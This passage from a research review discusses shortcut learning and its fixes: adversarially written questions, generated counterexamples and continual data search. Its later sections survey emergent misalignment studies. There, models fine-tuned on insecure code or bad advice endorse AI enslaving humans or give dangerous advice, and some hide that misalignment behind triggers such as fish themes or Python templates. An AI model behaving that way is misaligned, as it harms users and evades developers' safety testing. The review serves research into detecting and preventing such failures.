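The researchers then built training sets of about 11,300 questions, with the same number of questions per passage in each. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT. Another was a random sample from the workers who had tried to fool it, successfully or not, and a third came from the workers without a model. These are the shares of exactly correct answers from RoBERTa after training on each:

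| Test | Questions that fooled BERT | All attempts to fool BERT | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier adversarial test | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| SQuAD | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| SearchQA | 15.3% | 17.0% | 24.9% |

Training on adversarial questions helped on tests that people had also written to fool models, including DROP. Ordinary questions were better for most other tests. For BERT, they gave significantly better results on nine of twelve outside datasets. Keeping only the adversarial questions that fooled the model usually made results worse, perhaps because it narrowed the range of questions further.

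The bonus for fooling BERT changed what workers asked. In validation sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so questions about them earned no bonus. Workers wrote more questions that needed arithmetic, and a few broke the rules by asking about the passage itself, for example which number in it was one less than the largest. A dataset of questions that a model gets wrong contains few examples of what the model already does well, so a new model trained only on that dataset has little chance to learn those things.

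More rounds might correct this, because each updated model should lead the writers to different weaknesses. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected examples over 20 rounds, using only ten paragraphs. In each round, workers wrote 550 hypotheses without a model, 550 trying to fool a fixed model and 550 trying to fool a model retrained after every round. Language researchers wrote a separate test set without trying to fool any model.

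Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. By the end, the model trained on adversarial examples, which were written to fool the updated model, reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Human accuracy was 93.2%. The adversarial examples were also more varied, and a classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 69.7% on them, compared with 75.4% on ordinary ones. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but a small number of them could replace many ordinary examples.

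These gains did not extend beyond the ten paragraphs. All three methods left the model about as accurate as at the start on MNLI and on HANS, a test where overlap in wording is misleading. In the randomised comparison, adversarial data also did not improve accuracy on most outside tests.

### Counterexamples made by a generator

Image generators can produce counterexamples more cheaply than people can. The 3,880 generated pictures that Yang and colleagues used to check spurious correlations for SpuriVerse cost about $310, or 8 cents each. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) used a generator to make four new versions of each training photograph with different backgrounds. One program locates the object, another traces its outline, and the generator adds a new scene around it, such as a lake,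 a mountain or a forest.

The network first learns to produce similar features for versions of the same object on different backgrounds, and then trains on the labels with group DRO. These are the worst-group accuracies that Yadav and colleagues report:

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
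| Last-layer retraining | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| Recombining parts of existing pictures | 92.4% | 78.3% | 84.9% |
| Generated backgrounds | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

The method's advantage is clearest on MetaShift. On Waterbirds and NICO++, last-layer retraining did almost as well without any new pictures. The generated pictures also don't account for the whole gain. Without the stage that compares versions of the same bird, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.6%, lower than group DRO's in the table. The method relies on knowing that the background is the spurious feature.

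A generator can introduce spurious features of its own. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) notes that generated pictures can contain artefacts, so adding more generated pictures does not necessarily raise accuracy. Suppose the makers of the cow and camel dataset add 450 generated cows on sand and 450 generated camels on grass to their 1,000 photographs. The background now predicts the animal correctly in only half the pictures. But if the network can detect generated pictures, it can follow the background in real photographs and reverse the rule in generated ones. This combined rule would correctly classify 950 real pictures and all 900 generated ones, or 97.4% of the total. On new photographs, the network would behave exactly as if nobody had added anything. Making new versions of every picture, as Yadav and colleagues did, reduces this risk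 because the artefacts then appear in every group.

Generators also learn to approximate how features occur together in their own training data, including spurious combinations (*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, 2026). For example, when an existing editing method made young women in celebrity photographs look old, it sometimes put dark patches on their chins, because older men in the data often had beards (*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, 2025).

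Unintended changes to an image can defeat the purpose of adding it as a counterexample. According to *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), some methods change a person's gender along with their hair colour. A developer who wanted more pictures of blond men could get blond women instead, which would strengthen the correlation between blond hair and being female. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) reports that written instructions alone often fail to prevent unintended changes.

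### Replacing the fixed dataset with a continual search

All these methods produce another fixed dataset. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette argue in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) that any such dataset, however large, will be incomplete and will go out of date. They propose a continual search for the data the current model would learn most from. Methods that select or reweight examples perform only part of this search, because they are limited to data already collected.

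Simply retraining a model on its own experience isn't enough. Jiang and colleagues imagine a shopping assistant that finds good prices on Amazon. It visits Amazon more often, collects more data there and gets better at using the site, until it never looks anywhere else. To avoid this, the search has to look deliberately for data that challenge the model. In simplified form, it looks for the data source or task m with the highest value of

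C(m) + α · D(m) − β · G(m)

- C(m) is the learning potential, which is high if the model does badly on m but can improve quickly.
- D(m) is the distance from sources the search has already found, which rewards variety.
- G(m) is the distance from tasks that people care about, which keeps the search relevant.
- α and β set how much variety and relevance count.

For a model that already recognises cows on grass, another image of a cow in a meadow would have little learning potential, while one of a cow on a beach would have more. The search could therefore find useful counterexamples before anyone had identified the background as a problem, if someone could label them correctly.

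A search can satisfy its criterion in unintended ways, just as a classifier can satisfy its training objective with a shortcut. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge several versions of this problem. A search for learning potential alone may settle on nonsensical tasks. A search that rewards novelty or prediction errors may get stuck on random noise, which remains unpredictable however much the model learns. Also rewarding variety does not solve this, because useless tasks can vary endlessly.

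Measures of progress have the same weakness. An agent that repeatedly fails at new mazes and then solves them could show steady improvement while learning only to solve mazes. Keeping the search close to tasks people have chosen helps, but if β is too high, the search may miss the unfamiliar conditions it was meant to find. Deliberately collecting difficult data also makes the training set less like the conditions the model will be used in.

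Jiang and colleagues present no experiment and leave open how to set the weights. The risk appeared on a small scale in the randomised trial by Kaushik and colleagues, even though people did the searching. They paid workers for questions that a model got wrong, and the workers wrote such questions partly by avoiding dates and asking about the numbers in a passage.

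## Experiments on narrow fine-tuning of language models

When a classifier relies on the background to tell cows from camels, the shortcut causes errors only in classifying animals. A language model uses the same parameters to answer questions on every subject, so fine-tuning it on a narrow dataset can also change its answers to unrelated questions. The training loss doesn't measure these changes because it covers only the fine-tuning task.

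Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat assistant on programming requests, each paired with code that contains a security flaw. At least three rules fit this dataset perfectly:

| Rule | Programming requests | Ordinary questions | Ordinary questions laid out like the programming requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write flawed code, otherwise behave as before | Flawed code | Harmless | Harmless |
| Act against the user everywhere | Flawed code | Harmful | Harmful |
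| Act against the user when the prompt resembles the training data | Flawed code | Harmless | Harmful |

Testing a model on new programming requests does not show which of these rules it learned. A model that follows the second rule shows *emergent misalignment*, which is broadly harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The third rule is harder to detect because a model that follows it behaves well on ordinary questions.

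### The insecure code experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial programming tasks. The requests never mentioned security, and each response was code with a vulnerability and no comment. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what to do when bored. Some answers contained dangerous advice, and others said that AI should enslave humans. On eight such questions, a GPT-4o judge rated 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers as misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

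The 20% rate is probably higher than a neutral choice of questions would give. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers picked the eight questions afterwards, because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the misalignment. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did comply, but did not show the same misalignment on harmless questions, whereas the insecure code models typically still refused harmful requests. In the third control, the responses contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class, and this largely prevented the misalignment. Betley and colleagues infer that the intention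 behind the responses matters more than their content.

Other datasets have the same effect. One contains only number sequences from a model instructed to be evil, with the instructions removed before fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues report that another study found misalignment rates of up to 40% after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Most such data comes from language models, but *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also used chemistry answers written by people on a question-and-answer site. Both the most downvoted and the most upvoted answers caused broad misalignment, though the upvoted ones caused less, so part of the effect may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from bad content.

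### Rival explanations

One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character, or *persona*, that the model can already imitate. Training on much of the internet teaches a model to imitate malicious writers as well as helpful ones. Someone who provides flawed code without a warning resembles a malicious writer, so fine-tuning on such examples may strengthen that whole character instead of a single coding habit.

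Experiments on the inner workings of models support this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small set of directions in a model's internal features that were present before fine-tuning and shared by four unrelated subject areas. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model without this fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared the attention heads, the components that pass information between words, of separately fine-tuned models. Three of the five highest-ranked head locations were the same in every model. This is weaker evidence than the blocking experiment, because heads in the same location can do different things.

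Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training data, and they reject the persona account. They ran 822 prompts from real chatbot users through each model before fine-tuning and measured how far the model's internal features for each prompt lay from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance increased. This probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because they averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and reported the network layer that gave the best result.

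They also changed the format of three datasets while keeping the content, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. Misalignment on the standard questions fell by 52.5% on average. In one model, the internal direction associated with misalignment after medical training was similar to the one after financial training (cosine similarity 0.77), but unrelated to the one after insecure code training (−0.04). Removing the insecure code direction from the medically trained model made it more misaligned. If every dataset strengthened one malicious character in the same way, removing that direction should have made the model less misaligned.

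These results are evidence against a single persona that every bad dataset activates, but they are consistent with a persona that appears only in certain contexts. Distance may predict where the harmful behaviour appears, while the persona explains why training on flawed code leads a model to praise tyrants and not just to write more flawed code.

A third explanation, which Zhang and colleagues report as a finding of earlier work, is that training reaches a generally harmful solution more easily than one confined to the subject of the dataset. This resembles simplicity bias. They tried to steer one model towards a narrower solution by varying how the step size rose and fell during fine-tuning on risky financial advice. No schedule clearly improved the model's behaviour on other subjects without raising the training loss. In most of their other runs, too, misalignment grew as the training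 loss fell.

Fine-tuning can also erode a model's earlier safety training, but that cannot fully explain the misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-Coder that had received no safety training. Fine-tuning on insecure code made it misaligned in a test formatted as a programming task, while fine-tuning on secure code did not.

### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure code experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, power and violence, and had each model complete every sentence three times. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. They also compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general.

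GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly worse than their secure copies with both random seeds. Three more were worse with one seed, a sign of underspecification. The table shows how much of the coding task the five had learned at the last checkpoint before a significant difference appeared:

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
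|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | No significant effect | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | No significant effect | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | No significant effect | 100% |

The count of two out of twelve depends partly on noise. With the first seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base scored 1.34 points below its secure copy, a larger gap than Qwen3-235B's 1.02, but DeepSeek's scores varied too much for the gap to be significant.

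Stopping early would have avoided significant misalignment in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. OpenAI doesn't give customers intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead reduced its learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would be a simple remedy. In their runs on a Qwen model, secure and insecure training began to diverge after about 40 steps, while performance on the coding task kept improving. The two studies differ less than they seem to, because a small loss of task performance can be acceptable. But a checkpoint that shows no significant difference may still be slightly misaligned, or misaligned on prompts outside the test. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial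 prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

Early stopping was also less useful with reckless medical advice. All 12 models fine-tuned on it became misaligned by the same test, on average after 39% of the task, and in no run could early stopping prevent this while keeping 90% of the task performance. However, some of these failures may be the trained behaviour, because the test's questions about safety and harm are close to the subject of medical advice. Seven of the 12 models also became less truthful, which is better evidence that the effects of the training had spread.

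Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open models on 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out questions from the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 50% to 75%, for example, is half of the largest possible increase, so Δ is 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Both extremes should be interpreted with caution, because the fine-tuning method applied to only part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture, and Ministral-3-14B also became less capable, which can look like misalignment.

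Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible to misalignment, with a correlation of 0.67. A newer comparison by Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between susceptibility and model size. Both results could be right, because the largest model in the newer comparison has 70 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only above 200 billion. Their correlation depends on a few very large models.

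The measured effect also depends on the choice of questions. After insecure code training, Domingues and colleagues found an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across the eight models on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but an average shift of 0.18 in discrimination. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so they could not measure how much the results vary with the seed.

### Diluting bad examples with good ones

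The good examples in a large dataset might outweigh a few bad ones. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the data to cause emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether diluting the bad examples with good ones removes the misalignment or only keeps it from appearing in answers to the usual questions.

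Their first dataset consisted of recipes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and every other recipe was safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% poisonous fish recipes, then asked the eight standard questions and a version of each with a fish or sea theme. Neither model gave any misaligned answers to the standard questions. After training on the 20% mixture, GPT-4o gave these shares of misaligned answers to three of the pairs:

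| Subject of the question | Standard version | Fish or sea version |
|---|---|---|
| Making money quickly | 0% | 4.3% |
| Guests for a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |
| Boredom on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |

The misaligned answers went beyond poisonous recipes, so the model had learned broader harmful behaviour and tied it to a theme. Its accuracy on a standard test of truthfulness did not fall.

The second dataset combined the insecure code with ordinary helpful chat, which differs from the code in both subject and layout. Dubiński and colleagues asked the eight questions both in the usual way and with an instruction to fill in a template and give the answer as a Python string, as in the programming tasks. The instruction was harmless, and GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers with this instruction.

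With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o's misalignment rate on the plain questions stayed below 0.4%, and GPT-4.1's below 2.1%. The template gave a different picture:

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, with template | GPT-4.1, with template |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Cutting the share of insecure code in GPT-4o's fine-tuning data from 90% to 20% lowered the rate of misaligned answers by less than three percentage points. Models trained on data with only 5% insecure code still showed some misalignment. On certain questions, a smaller share of insecure code led to more misaligned answers than a larger one, and repeated training runs confirmed that this was not due to chance.

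### Adding good examples afterwards

Developers can also fine-tune on good examples after the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 helpful chat examples. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the template, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, or about 10 in 2,400, and these came from two of the eight questions.

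Dubiński and colleagues stress that the misalignment rate with the template was still ten times the rate without it, but the later training left a far lower absolute rate than mixing did. The 6,000 code examples made up about 38% of the data across the two stages. Mixtures with a smaller share of insecure code left a misalignment rate above 20%, so the order of the examples seems to matter a great deal. In a mixture, the model trains on insecure code until the end, whereas a second stage of chat alone gives it time to unlearn.

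Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, show that such a repair can easily mislead. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to cure the misalignment, and a further round of bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. The model may have used length as a shortcut for telling good advice from bad.

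### Giving the bad examples an excuse

A third approach keeps the bad examples but changes the prompts so that the responses seem acceptable. Betley and colleagues tried this in a control where users asked for insecure code for teaching, and found it harmless. Dubiński and colleagues tested the control again with questions that mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while those trained on secure code almost never did. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so the original finding largely holds for that model.

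In *inoculation prompting*, researchers add one fixed instruction to every bad training example, requesting or explaining the bad behaviour, and remove it when people use the model. They hope the model will attribute the behaviour to the instruction. In one test, Dubiński and colleagues mixed 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography with about 3,000 ordinary training examples. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions formatted like those 90 examples. With inoculation, most of the models did so in at most 1% of answers, although the researchers excluded one run in ten, in which inoculation had failed. When they restored the training instruction, which told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, the share rose to almost 100%. Some models also gave the name Hitler when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters,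 apparently because the wording was similar.

Two changes to a dataset of deliberately wrong trivia answers reduced misalignment in models fine-tuned on it. With the training instruction restored, GPT-4.1 gave 21.6% misaligned answers when another model had written the wrong answers and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training answers included the reasoning behind them. The rate was 6.3% when the researchers had the other model reason before answering and then deleted the reasoning, so the visible reasoning explains only a small part of the improvement.

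Dubiński and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that inoculation prompting, which it uses in training Claude, reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic's training used reinforcement learning, which Dubiński and colleagues did not cover in their experiments. They describe their set-up as "small-scale and artificial", and it cannot show how often conditional misalignment occurs in commercial models. They also accept that all three methods lower the overall rate of harmful answers.

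Screening data and adding clean data are both unreliable safeguards. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that harmful training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data that does little on its own.

### Similarities to classical shortcuts, and differences

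Conditional misalignment more closely resembles the cow and camel problem. In the mixture of code and chat, every example laid out as a programming task is harmful and every chat example is harmless. The layout therefore predicts harm perfectly, as the background would predict the animal if no cow ever stood on sand. Adding more chat does not weaken this link, just as adding more cows on grass would not. The missing counterexamples are secure code in the same layout and, in the recipe data, safe fish dishes. Tülu 3's accidental patterns arose in a similar way.

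The broad form of emergent misalignment differs more from a classical shortcut, which is usually a link that someone could find by counting features in the training data. Nothing in the 6,000 pieces of flawed code connects them with enslaving humans. If the persona explanation is right, that connection comes from the model's earlier training, so counting words or layouts in the fine-tuning data would not reveal it. The photographs of cows also contained a better rule that a model could have learned, based on the animals' shapes. The insecure code data contains no such rule for behavior outside programming, because it has no examples of that behavior.

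A classifier that relies on a shortcut becomes less accurate when conditions change, whereas the model trained on fish recipes remained as truthful as before on ordinary questions. This is closer to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent also keeps its skills. Betley and colleagues still distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralization, because the harmful behaviour is scattered and has no consistent goal.

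Testing for conditional misalignment, like testing for an unknown spurious feature, is difficult when the tester does not know the cue. Dubiński and colleagues knew which prompts to try because they knew that their bad examples looked like Python templates or concerned fish. A developer who does not know which examples are bad is unlikely to guess the cue. Dubiński and colleagues suggest testing on as wide a range of prompts as possible and using search tools such as SURF, but they doubt that even broad testing would reliably find every trigger.
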